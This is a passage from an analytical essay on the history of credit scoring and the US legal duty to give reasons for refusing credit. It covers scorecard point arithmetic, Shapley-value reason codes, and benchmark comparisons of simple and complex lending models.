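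Lenders had reasons besides compliance to adopt credit scoring. At a public forum recorded in the Federal Trade Commission's *The Consumer and Credit Scoring* (1999), Fair Isaac's general counsel, Peter McCorkell, emphasised control. Loan officers told to "tighten up" will each respond differently, whereas raising the cut-off by five points has a predictable effect on acceptances and late payments. McCorkell thought that in small business lending, more lenders had probably adopted scoring for automation. A loan that took an officer 10 to 12 hours to assess took 15 to 30 minutes with scoring. McCorkell was promoting his firm's product, and small business scoring came long after the 1970s, but a lender would have wanted these savings whatever the law required.

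Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (*Harvard Business Review*), argued that a points system can be objective and still discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. Ward's thought a lender had treated an applicant fairly if it had calculated the risk correctly from its past accounts. Capon, like Sullivan, was concerned with the calculation's effect on the individual, who might be a much better risk than others with the same answers. A simpler formula would not have met this objection, because a ten-question card judges people by group averages just as a neural network does.

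In all these arguments, the alternative to a scorecard was a loan officer. None of the witnesses Poon quotes mentions a more complex formula that the law kept a lender from using. Their silence is weak evidence, since Fair Isaac and its one new competitor had no such product to defend. But the hearings provide no evidence that lenders gave up better models because of the duty to give reasons.

The preference for formulas that regulators can check might later have helped scorecards compete with complex models. An examiner can read the points for each answer from a scorecard, as Feldman did, but not from a neural network. The examiner can still see which facts go into the network and compare acceptance rates between groups, which covers much of what a discrimination case needs. Any remaining advantage for scorecards would come from the ban on discrimination, so it could influence a lender even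 if the lender never had to send an applicant a reason.

### The score as the only accurate reason

The duty to give reasons attracted much less attention in 1976 than the ban on discrimination. The White House file on the amendments contains written comments from eight federal agencies, none of which suggested that lenders would have trouble working out reasons from a score. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board did not oppose the duty. The Office of Consumer Affairs reported that much of the criticism in Congress had been about the cost of written notices, but it thought the extra cost would be negligible because nearly all the lenders affected already had to notify applicants under the 1970 act.

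President Ford's signing statement devoted only one sentence to the duty. His aides were far more interested in the bill as a response to foreign boycotts that might lead American lenders to discriminate on religious grounds. The agencies had only a few days to comment and were not lenders, so the file is a poor guide to what the credit industry feared. It does show that the President was warned about paperwork and damages, and that nobody told him the duty would freeze the design of scoring systems.

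Fortney recalls that Fair Isaac and other developers of scoring systems objected that the only accurate reason for a refusal was the score itself. In their view, the applicant had scored below the lender's cutoff for acceptable risk. Fortney says neither Congress nor the Federal Reserve Board's staff accepted this.

The developers had a point. The applicant on the 1977 sample card lost the most points for a bad credit bureau rating, but could have passed with the same rating and better answers elsewhere. Ward's had likewise told Congress in 1975 that no single characteristic could cause a rejection. This made scoring sound fairer than a blanket rule about age, but it also made it harder to give a specific reason for a rejection.

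A lender can very easily explain a refusal based on a blanket rule, but a scorecard doesn't produce such a clear reason. In a November 1973 letter from Sioux Falls, before federal law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, MasterCharge told an applicant that insurance rules barred the bank from issuing cards to people over 65. The explanation was specific and presumably true, and it gave campaigners excellent evidence against the lender.

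Congress and the Board still had good grounds for resisting the developers. Even when several facts together cause a refusal, a lender can name the ones that lowered the score most. Telling an applicant only that the score was too low would have defeated one purpose of the duty to give reasons, because the applicant would not learn what to correct or improve. Regulation B therefore does not accept a low score as a sufficient reason.

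Fortney gave this account more than thirty years later, as an industry lawyer who thought scoring had kept its promises and who opposed several proposed restrictions on it. She says the rules required lenders to select "the four principal factors" behind a low score, but neither the act nor Regulation B fixes a number. She may have mistaken the regulator's later advice, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, for a rule. She also says lenders eventually stopped letting staff override scores, but Poon reports that overrides continued, and in 1997 a federal bank regulator was still telling its examiners to concentrate on them.

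She began working on the subject in 1977, after Congress had written "specific reasons" into the act, so she probably saw firsthand the argument over how to apply the duty but not the one over whether to enact it. She is still fairly credible on the central point, because she had little to gain from recalling an argument that the industry lost, and the argument follows naturally from what Ward's had said in public at the time.

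If she is right, scorecard makers were the first to complain that the duty to give reasons did not suit their models, which counts against the claim that the duty protected simple models. In the late 1970s the duty was an extra burden on scoring, and a loan officer who had turned someone down for changing jobs too often could meet it more easily. The anti-discrimination rules gave lenders a reason to buy scorecards, but the duty to give reasons, if it had any effect at first, made scorecards slightly less convenient.

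*Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* (Taylor, 1980), a law review article, examined the duty to give specific reasons in both judgmental lending and statistical scoring. Four years after Congress acted, lawyers were still working out what counted as a specific reason, even for the simplest scoring systems.

### A reason that led to a bill

Scoring firms had to supply lenders with reason codes, which were standard phrases for adverse action notices. According to Poon, one of Fair Isaac's codes, sent out by a lender, caused so much offence that it prompted a Senate bill against credit card redlining, the practice of refusing people cards because of where they live. Lenders often had a different scorecard for each region, so location was built into their scoring.

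Bill Fair testified on the bill before the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs. The published record, *Credit card redlining* (1979), dates the hearing to 4 and 5 June 1979, though Poon places it in 1978. Fair said little about location. He argued that every fact Congress removed from a scorecard would cause lenders to accept more people who would not repay. When Senator Levin asked whether the law should let him use race if it helped the prediction, Fair said yes. He gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin.

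Fair stood to lose business if scorecards became less accurate, so his forecast is no more reliable than any other witness's. His candour about race is more credible, because it can only have hurt his case. He also proposed that if Congress wanted to favour women, it should tell lenders how much higher women's acceptance rate had to be, whether 1% or 10%, and let them use the full set of facts to meet that target. He thought the existing approach hid the social choice inside the scoring system, where nobody could measure it.

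The redlining dispute is the clearest sign from the decade that the duty to give reasons affected scoring. Applicants who would once have received a vague refusal could now see that a lender had counted an objectionable fact, and could complain to a senator. A lender that expected such complaints had good reason to avoid characteristics that would look bad in a rejection letter, even if they predicted repayment well. Avoiding them would change the questions on the scorecard, but the lender could still use the answers to acceptable questions in a more complex formula.

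The duty to give reasons was at first a nuisance for scorecard makers, but it may later have become an obstacle for their competitors, though nobody mentioned this at the time. By 1979 Fair Isaac had a working method for turning a low score into phrases that a lender could print, and its customers had begun to build their notices around it. Anyone who later wanted to sell those customers a different kind of model would have to produce reasons too. How difficult that would be depends on how a lender gets from a score to a list of reasons, and on whether the same calculation works for a model that does more than add up points.

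## How reasons are calculated from a score

To list the reasons for a low score, a lender has to know how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered it. This is fairly easy to work out on a scorecard, but the points alone do not determine which reasons to give.

### From repayment records to points

The logistic regression behind most modern scorecards predicts the odds of repayment. If 80 out of 100 borrowers repay, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The regression works with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because influences that multiply the odds simply add up on that scale:

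log-odds of repayment = constant + (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + …

There is one weight and one value for each characteristic. A computer finds the constant and the weights that best fit the lender's past accounts. The values are usually not the raw facts. The developer divides each characteristic into bands and gives each band a number, its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln (share of all good borrowers who fall in the band ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in the band)

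A positive weight of evidence means the band is safer than average, and a negative one means it is riskier. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with 4,000 simulated borrowers, of whom 818 defaulted. The riskiest band of debt-to-income ratio contains 9.7% of the good borrowers and 35.2% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence is ln(0.097 ÷ 0.352), or about −1.28.

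| Debt-to-income ratio | Good borrowers | Defaulters | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 427 | 35 | 1.14 | 298.3 |
| 10 to 25% | 1,068 | 126 | 0.78 | 287.2 |
| 25 to 40% | 832 | 166 | 0.25 | 271.0 |
| 40 to 60% | 545 | 203 | −0.37 | 251.8 |
| 60% or more | 310 | 288 | −1.28 | 223.7 |

A developer could instead use the regression to estimate a separate weight for every band. A card with 20 characteristics of eight bands each would then need 160 weights, compared with 20 under weight of evidence. A lender with a new product may have too few accounts to estimate 160 weights reliably.

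The last step turns log-odds into points. The developer decides how many points should double the odds and which score should stand for some chosen odds. Doubling the odds always adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the log-odds. If that is to be worth 20 points, one unit of log-odds is worth 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9 points. If a score of 600 is to mean odds of 50 to 1, the developer must also add an offset of 600 − 28.9 × ln 50, or about 487. The points for a band are then:

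points = 28.9 × weight × weight of evidence + an equal share of what is left over

The remainder is the offset plus the regression's constant converted into points. The example has two characteristics, debt ratio and type of employment, so each gets half of this, or 263.2 points. A self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 32% scores 271.0 for debt and 260.9 for employment. The total of 531.9 corresponds to a 17.5% chance of default.

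Because the equal shares are only a convention, the lender has to find the main reason for a low score by comparing each characteristic's points with some standard, not by picking the characteristic with the fewest points. The answer depends on which standard the lender uses. This applicant scores 27.3 points below the best band on debt and 15.6 below it on employment, which makes debt the main reason. But the applicant scores 2.7 points above the average of the 4,000 borrowers on debt and 4.2 below it on employment, so by that standard debt is not a reason at all.

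The developer's choice of bands also affects the reasons. When Bücker and colleagues built a 16-characteristic scorecard from home-equity loan data, their software divided the time since the last late payment into bands, but risk did not fall steadily as that time increased. The data came from a competition whose rules required a steady fall, so they merged two bands by hand. Without the merger, some applicants would have lost points for going longer without a late payment, and a notice naming that characteristic would have misled them.

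### Two lists for one refusal

The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, narrows the choice of standard to two. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off.

This example uses an invented scorecard with four characteristics and a cut-off of 125. Utilisation is the share of available credit that a person is using, and inquiries are recent requests for credit.

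| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, just above cut-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 15 | 40 | 25 | 22 | 7 |
| Late payments | 30 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 18 |
| File age | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 | 27 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 155 | 65 | 127 | 37 |

The applicant falls 35 points short. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason for the refusal is utilisation, followed by late payments. When the comparison is with people who only just passed, the main reason is late payments, followed by file age. Utilisation drops to third because people near the cut-off also tend to use a lot of their available credit.

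Both lists are correct. A lender with only four characteristics could avoid the problem by naming all of them, but on a card with 16 the comparison could determine which four appear in the letter. The commentary also lets a lender calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. Two lenders with the same card could therefore give the same applicant different reasons.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither comparison uses the boundary between acceptance and refusal. The second comes close on a scorecard, because the averages for people who just passed add up to a total just above the cut-off. But an applicant who improves on every reason in the letter can still be refused. Suppose the letter lists late payments and file age, and the applicant raises both to the average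 of those who just passed. The total rises by 28 points to 118, and the lender refuses again. To pass, the applicant also needs the 7 points for utilisation, which the letter left out.

So even a scorecard has no unique list of reasons. Its advantage is that once the lender has chosen a comparison, it can produce the list by subtraction, and an examiner with the card and the averages can check it. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either of the commentary's methods.

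### When two facts act together

Subtraction doesn't work when the effect of one fact depends on another. For example, a model might take away 40 points from applicants who have both high utilisation and a short credit file, but nothing for either alone.

| Points lost | Long file | Short file |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 0 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 0 | 40 |

A scorecard with separate points for the two characteristics cannot reproduce this table, because it would have to deduct no points for high utilisation alone, none for a short file alone, and 40 for both together.

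An applicant with both problems can recover all 40 points by fixing either one. If the lender measures each characteristic by what the applicant would gain from fixing it alone, utilisation and file age each account for 40 points, for a total of 80, twice what the applicant lost. If the lender instead starts with a record that has neither problem and adds either problem alone, each accounts for no points. The two calculations always agree on a scorecard.

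*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes averaging the points lost to a factor across the possible values of the other factor. Utilisation lowers the score by 40 points if the file is short and by nothing if it is long, so its share is the average, 20 points. File age also gets 20, and the two shares add up to the 40 points lost. Nair, Feng and colleagues worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, which had to solve this problem itself.

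### Shapley values

This average is the simplest case of a Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In credit scoring, the players are the facts in the applicant's record, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an accepted record, called the baseline.

The calculation starts with the baseline and replaces its facts with the applicant's, one at a time, until the whole record is the applicant's. Each replacement changes the score by some amount. Because the amounts can depend on the order, the lender repeats the process for every possible order. A fact's Shapley value is the average change it causes. As a formula, with K facts in total:

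Shapley value of fact k = sum over every set S of the other facts of [s! × (K − s − 1)! ÷ K!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the change from the baseline score when the facts in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep their baseline values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the facts in which those in S, and no others, come before k.

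The method also handles the earlier case of a lender that refuses people only when a high card balance, a short history and three recent loan applications occur together. If the combination lowers the score by 40 points, the score drops only when the last of the three facts is added. Each fact comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each is assigned 13.3 points of the drop.

Shapley showed that his formula is the only one that meets a few conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. These conditions are sensible, but they do not come from credit law, and a lender could reasonably want something else. Suppose the applicant with high utilisation and a short file also lost 30 points for late payments. Shapley values rank late payments first, with 30 points against 20 for each of the others. But fixing utilisation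 alone would gain the applicant 40 points, while fixing late payments alone would gain only 30. Someone who wants to improve a score would prefer a ranking based on these gains, even though they add up to more than the total points lost.

On a scorecard, Shapley values can reproduce the results of a method that the official commentary approves. A fact is worth the same number of points whatever order the facts are added in, so its Shapley value is the difference in points between the applicant and the baseline record. If a lender averages these differences over everyone who scored just above the cut-off, it gets the gaps of 7, 18, 10 and 2 in the earlier table. A lender can therefore make a good argument that Shapley values extend an approved method to models with interactions, though the commentary doesn't mention Shapley values or interactions.

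### How the baseline changes the reasons

The equal split of 20 and 20 assumed a baseline with low utilisation and a long file. If the baseline is instead an accepted applicant with high utilisation and a long file, the only relevant difference from the refused applicant is file age, which gets all 40 points. If the baseline has low utilisation and a short file, utilisation gets all 40. A lender that averages over many accepted applicants will get a split in between, depending on how many of each kind it includes.

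Lenders commonly use the best or nearly the best value of every characteristic as the baseline, but Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest acceptable record. This would be most useful to the applicant, but it differs from person to person, which makes it harder for a lender to explain its choice.

Their own example, a neural network trained on simulated credit card accounts, shows why the choice of baseline matters. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 25%, and one applicant has a 29.4% chance. The baseline, which uses the 75th percentile of each characteristic, has a 1.6% chance. Credit age accounts for about 60% of the difference in log-odds between the two, and inquiries in the past year for 31%. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the applicant is about 94 points below the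 baseline but only about 6 below the cut-off. The explanation therefore covers a gap about 15 times as large as the one that caused the refusal. A baseline closer to the cut-off could put the reasons in a different order.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses simulated data to measure how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. The model is a large set of decision trees. Each refused applicant is compared with 50 people who only just passed, chosen first at random and then by how similarly the trees sorted their records and the applicant's. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants.

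One applicant had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly chosen group was also using 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late account, so late payments were the main reason. Everyone in the more similar group had a late account, but they were using only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the main reason. This case was chosen because the change was unusually large, but across all the refusals, the choice of comparison group still mattered more than errors in the model. When the group was kept fixed and the model was replaced with the true formula behind the simulated data, the main reason stayed the same 93% of the time.

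A scorecard has the same weakness, as the table with a cut-off of 125 shows. The lender must choose a comparison group for either kind of model. With a complex model, it must also decide how to divide the effects of combined factors among those factors, and its choice of group can change that division.

Overlapping facts cause another problem. To calculate Shapley values, the lender has to score records that combine the applicant's values with the baseline's, and some of these records are impossible. Suppose the applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit, and the baseline owes $2,000 on a $20,000 limit. Replacing only the baseline's utilisation with the applicant's produces a record with a $2,000 balance, a $20,000 limit and 90% utilisation instead of 10%. No real borrower has such a record, so the model has never learned how to score one.

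The usual remedy is to group related facts and replace them together, which can change the reasons considerably. For another refused applicant in the neural network example, the four largest contributions were credit age and three measures of late payment. A lender that listed all four would have given essentially the same reason three times. When the late-payment measures were grouped, they accounted for 76% of the difference and credit age for 30%. These add up to more than 100% because there were also small contributions in the applicant's favour.

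But grouping makes the notice harder to word, because the lender has to name a specific factor and the calculation identifies only a group. If the credit card group contributes most, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

### Conditional weight of evidence

Ordinary weight of evidence belongs to a band, so everyone in the band gets the same value. The October 2026 paper on tree models proposes a version that belongs to the individual applicant. It asks how much a characteristic changes the estimated risk once the lender knows everything else in the record:

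conditional weight of evidence = log-odds of default given the full record − log-odds of default given the record without the characteristic

This version uses the odds of default instead of repayment, so a positive number now counts against the applicant. Suppose people whose records otherwise match the applicant's have a 10% chance of default, and the applicant's credit card use raises that to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, which is about 23 points if 20 points double the odds.

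The record without the characteristic does not mean a record with a zero in its place. It means an average over the values found among people who match the applicant in every other respect. Few people match exactly, so the lender has to estimate this average. The best method in the paper takes three steps:

1. Train the tree model on full records.
2. Train another model to predict the first model's estimated probabilities from records that leave out the characteristic.
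3. Convert both models' estimates for the applicant to log-odds and subtract.

In the simulation, this method was more accurate than training the reduced model directly on who defaulted. Its typical error was between 0.09 and 0.18 log-odds, depending on the characteristic, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for direct training. By design, a young credit file in the simulated data raised the risk for people who used little of their credit and lowered it for people who used more. Where file age mattered noticeably, the new method nearly always got the direction right, while ordinary weight of evidence did so in only 28% of cases. Ordinary weight of evidence was bound to fail this test because it gives each band a fixed value, and the paper does not suggest that real credit files behave this way.

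The values do not generally add up to the total evidence in the record. If two entries report the same late payment, removing either one loses no information, so both get a value of zero even though the late payment matters. Two facts that are informative only in combination can each get the full amount, much like the two 40s in the interaction example. In the simulation, the sum was noticeably below the total for 75 to 81% of refused applicants and noticeably above it for 15 to 21%. Shapley values do add up to the total, because they average over every order in which the facts could enter.

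Even then, the result is not a reason for an adverse action, according to the paper. Conditional weight of evidence compares applicants with people whose records are otherwise the same, many of whom the lender may also have refused. A reason has to explain why this applicant scored lower than people who passed. Suppose an applicant has several late payments and uses about as much credit as other people with similar late payments. Their credit use would have a conditional value close to zero, but it could still be a main reason for the refusal if people who passed use much less. An analyst can use the method to check what a characteristic indicates about risk, but the lender still needs Shapley values, or something like them, to write the notice.

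### What a short list of reasons assumes

Barocas and colleagues question whether any short list of factors can help an applicant, however carefully the lender calculates it. They examine principal reasons together with counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. They argue that both depend on four assumptions:

1. Each factor corresponds to something the applicant can do.
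2. The lender can put different factors on a common scale using only its own data.
3. The factors matter only for this decision and not elsewhere in the applicant's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, moves in one direction as a factor improves, and leads only to a yes or a no.

The main example shows how the first assumption can fail. An applicant who learns that their income is too low may take a better-paid job. But the new job resets their length of employment to zero, so they may still be refused if the model also uses that characteristic. Waiting for a raise could have worked better, because both would have risen together. If the notice mentioned only income, the applicant had no way of knowing this.

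The second assumption causes more trouble for counterfactual explanations than for a scorecard. To find the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, a lender has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year in a job. Depending on its data, one lender might choose $5,000 and another $10,000. Barocas and colleagues say that the commentary's methods face the same problem because they compare an applicant's characteristics with the average. But under those methods, lenders compare the points for each factor, which are already on a common scale. Log-odds provide a common scale for a complex model. Neither scale measures the effort a change would take. In the example with a cut-off of 125, the applicant could perhaps recover the 25 points for utilisation in a month by paying off a card, but would need years to recover the 15 for file age.

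Other circumstances can also make the implied advice bad. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should probably not stay in their current job to improve a credit score. The fourth assumption fails whenever a lender updates its model before the applicant has finished making changes. It also fails when what matters is the interest rate, since the changes that would get someone a loan at a high rate may differ from those that would get them a low rate.

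Barocas and colleagues also distinguish the purposes of the two kinds of explanation. A principal reason justifies a decision by naming what counted most against the applicant, even if they cannot change it. A counterfactual explanation gives advice, so it focuses on whatever is easiest to change and may leave out the factor that decided the matter. If a refusal depended mostly on something outside the applicant's control, advice about paying down a card could hide possible discrimination. This is a good argument against replacing principal reasons with advice, because Congress wanted the duty to give reasons mainly as a check on discrimination.

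They are also concerned that the lender can choose the comparison group. A lender that expected complaints about utilisation could compare applicants with those who just passed. In the four-characteristic example, this moves utilisation from first place to third among the reasons. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but the choice of comparison group helps determine which reasons are principal.

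Almost none of this depends on whether the model is simple. A scorecard can also contain length of employment and income, and its owner can revise it too. The exception is the direction of a factor's effect. A developer can inspect every band on a scorecard and merge those that go the wrong way. In a complex model, more debt might lower one applicant's score and raise the score of another with a higher income, unless the developer adds a monotonic constraint, a rule that lets a factor move the score in only one direction. Nair and colleagues think that all credit models should have such constraints where lenders expect a steady relationship. The constraint controls the direction of an effect, but its size can still depend on the rest of the applicant's record.

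### How much the mathematics favours scorecards

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* argues that more interpretable systems produce more accurate and consistent notices. The calculations partly support this. On a scorecard, the model alone determines how many points an applicant lost relative to a given average. When two characteristics interact, how much of their combined effect is assigned to each depends partly on a convention. But a scorecard's reasons are consistent only while the lender compares applicants to the same baseline.

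Calculating reasons from a scorecard takes one subtraction per characteristic. The tree model in the 2026 simulation had six groups of characteristics, so Shapley values required 64 scores for each comparison applicant, or 3,200 for each refusal. A clerk with a printed card could not have done this, but a modern computer can do it easily. The number of scores per comparison applicant doubles with each added characteristic and reaches about a million at 20, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. Above 20, they recommend grouping characteristics.

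For much of this period, the lack of an established method was probably a bigger obstacle than the cost. Shapley's formula dates from 1953, but the work Nair and colleagues cite on using it to explain statistical models began in 2014, and they adapted it to credit refusals in 2022. A lender that wanted to use a neural network in the 1990s would probably have had to devise its own way of finding reasons.

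However, the easy calculation requires only that the model add up separate effects, not that it use ten questions, bands or whole numbers. Nair and colleagues show that subtraction works equally well for a model that gives each characteristic its own smooth curve and adds the results. Such a model could have a hundred characteristics. Allowing pairs of characteristics to interact adds little work, since each pair needs only four calculations, or 180 in total for the 45 pairs in a model with ten characteristics.

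They even argue that bands make reasons worse, because a lender cannot justify a jump in points to an applicant. On Fair Isaac's 1977 sample card, for example, the points for time at an address jump by eight at three and a half years. This argument is overstated, because any cut-off separates nearly identical people, even if their scores change smoothly. But they are right that finding reasons does not require bands.

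The second link in the claim therefore holds mathematically for models with interactions. A lender that adds up separate effects can find its reasons more easily, and has fewer choices to defend, than one whose model combines facts in complicated ways. But this does not explain why lenders would have kept to a dozen characteristics and a printed table of points, since they could have found reasons in the same way with much more flexible additive models.

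## How much accuracy simple models give up

A lender can find its reasons for denying credit by subtraction if its model adds up separate effects. Such a model loses accuracy if repayment depends on combinations of facts that it leaves out, or if it treats individual facts too crudely. Researchers have measured this loss many times by fitting simple and complex models to the same loan records. They often report it as a difference in AUC, which requires further calculation to convert into money.

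### What a difference in AUC is worth

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.715. CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial data tables, averaged 0.764.

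Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender approves the 7,000 with the best scores. To get from AUC to defaults, assume that the scores of good borrowers and of defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUC then fixes how far apart the curves are, in standard deviations:

distance = √2 × z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the AUC. For logistic regression, z is 0.568 and the distance is 0.80. If the lender sets its cut-off so that exactly 7,000 people pass, it approves 6,575 good borrowers and 425 defaulters.

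| Method | AUC | Distance | Defaulters approved | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0.500 | 0 | 700 | 10.0% |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.80 | 425 | 6.1% |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.95 | 374 | 5.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 1.02 | 353 | 5.0% |

Using CatBoost instead of logistic regression avoids 51 of 425 defaults, or 12%. If each default costs $5,000, that saves $255,000, or about $36 for every loan approved. The lender could instead use CatBoost to approve about 6% more applicants with the same 425 defaults. TabPFN-3 avoids 72 defaults, or 17%.

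A large lender would want these savings, though logistic regression had already avoided 275 defaults compared with choosing at random. The example gives only a sense of scale, because real scores do not follow neat curves and AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off. Two models with the same AUC can therefore let through different numbers of defaulters at the cut-off a lender uses.

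### Thirty years of comparisons

The early results gave lenders little reason to switch from simple models to neural networks. In a 1996 study by Desai and others, neural networks separated good credit union borrowers from bad ones modestly but consistently better than linear models did (summarised in Fang, Chen and Ansell, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, 2026). In 2000, West found that neural networks generally beat logistic regression when carefully tuned.

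Baesens, Van Gestel and colleagues (2003) made the first large comparison in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, testing 17 methods on eight sets of loan records, some from major lenders in Britain and the Benelux countries. Neural networks did very well, but so did logistic regression and discriminant analysis, the method behind Fair Isaac's original scorecards. A lender that kept its scorecard through the 1980s and 1990s therefore probably gave up little accuracy, at least with the data it had.

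Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues updated this study in 2015 under the same main title, ranking 41 methods by six measures of accuracy on eight datasets of 690 to 150,000 loans. Logistic regression had an average rank of 19.3, just behind neural networks at 18.8. Random forests, which combine many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, averaged 14.8. The best method, at 8.8, combined predictions from a library of more than a thousand fitted models.

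Lessmann and colleagues also estimated the cost of errors, because ranks do not show how large the gaps between methods are. They counted both lending to a defaulter and refusing a good borrower, and assumed that the first cost between 2 and 50 times as much as the second. Compared with logistic regression, neural networks cut the total cost by an average of 3.4%, the top-ranked method by 4.8% and random forests by 5.7%, so the most accurate method was not the most profitable. Extra complexity did not reliably help. Single decision trees and methods that chose a different set of models for each applicant both ranked well below logistic regression.

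By 2026 the gap was easier to see. In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets. It also beat CatBoost on 13 of them, though by an average of only 0.015. CatBoost led logistic regression by 0.035, but a ranking test comparing the best method of each family with logistic regression found no significant difference between the two. With only 14 datasets, such a test could miss a real difference, so the result does not show that they are equally accurate.

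The gap also depends on how much data a lender has. With samples of 750 loans, the difference was negligible, with CatBoost scoring 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. In another experiment, the researchers removed defaulters from six large datasets. CatBoost led logistic regression by 0.770 to 0.716 when 15% of borrowers defaulted, but trailed it by 0.683 to 0.689 when only 0.25% did. TabPFN-3, a pretrained model, still led at the lower rate, with 0.718. A small lender with few defaults would thus have had little use for boosted trees, but might gain from a pretrained model, which became available only recently.

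A model that ranks borrowers well can still misestimate their risk. Logistic regression's predicted default rate was almost exactly right on average, while TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. This error matters little to a lender that simply approves the 7,000 best-ranked applicants, but more to one that uses the estimates to set interest rates or reserves, although the lender can correct the estimates in a separate step.

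### Why the gains may shrink in use

All these tests use past loans whose outcomes are known. Hand (2006), a statistician with long experience of credit data, argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that such tests exaggerate the advantage of complex methods. The argument starts from diminishing returns. The first few facts and the simplest formula capture the strongest patterns, which leaves less for later refinements to capture.

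Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple method, with the best published result on each of ten datasets from various fields. On every dataset, the simple method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over a baseline that put every case in the largest class. Hand acknowledged that this percentage can overstate how well the simple method does. On one dataset, it misclassified 8.3% of cases, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%, but still achieved 91% of the improvement.

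The second step of the argument is that the gains from small refinements are the first to disappear when borrowers change. Hand used records of unsecured 24-month loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. Hand fitted a linear formula and a decision tree to every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was more accurate at first, but its lead began to shrink at around the 40,000th customer.

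The bank would have had to wait two years to learn which of the first 5,000 customers repaid in full. By then it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree's advantage would already have been fading when the bank could first use the tree.

The example is good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about complex models, because Hand's complex model was a single decision tree, a type that did much worse than logistic regression in the 2015 comparison. A random forest, which combines hundreds of trees to make steadier predictions, might have kept its lead for longer. In a published reply, *Comment*, Stine reported having expected someone with Hand's experience to offer many more examples of complex models failing. Another statistician, Friedman (2006), objected in a separate *Comment* that new methods can be oversold and still be important progress. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed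 that the advances had been substantial and maintained only that they were smaller in practice than people often claimed.

None of the large comparisons settles how much accuracy simple models give up, because they do not test models on later borrowers. Baesens and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and predicted each part from the others, so the borrowers in the test came from the same period as those used to build the model. Prediction would be harder for a lender that built its model in a boom and used it in a recession, whether the model was complex or a simple scorecard. It is unclear which kind would lose more accuracy, though Hand's reasoning suggests that the finer patterns complex models use would be less likely to persist.

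Lenders also know the outcome only for people they accepted, the same flaw that spoiled Fair Isaac's test of race at Household Finance. If a lender refused nearly everyone with two recent late payments, the few it accepted probably had something else in their favour, such as a long relationship with the bank. A flexible model might fit this small group closely and then make poor predictions about ordinary applicants with similar records.

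The same problem can also make the old scorecard look worse than it is. The lender has already used it to reject the applicants with the worst scores, so the remaining borrowers differ less on the facts it uses. They may still differ more on the facts a new model uses, which would give that model an advantage. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and a lender could measure them only by approving some applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repaid.

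### Interpretable models at their best

Another problem with using these comparisons to judge scorecards is that the logistic regression Baesens and colleagues tested was simpler than a good scorecard. It used each numerical fact as a plain number instead of in bands, so each additional dollar of debt had the same effect on the log-odds. For the datasets with the most columns, the researchers also condensed the facts into at most 99 composite measures. This made the model harder to explain than a good scorecard, because a lender could hardly name such measures in a letter.

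Bücker and colleagues made a fairer comparison using the home-equity data behind their 16-characteristic scorecard. They set aside 2,615 of the 10,459 records for testing and fitted models to the rest. The alternatives to the scorecard included boosted trees, random forests and automated systems that searched for a good model for up to eight hours. The most complex models were only slightly more accurate than the scorecard. A logistic regression that used smooth curves instead of bands for 13 of the characteristics performed best.

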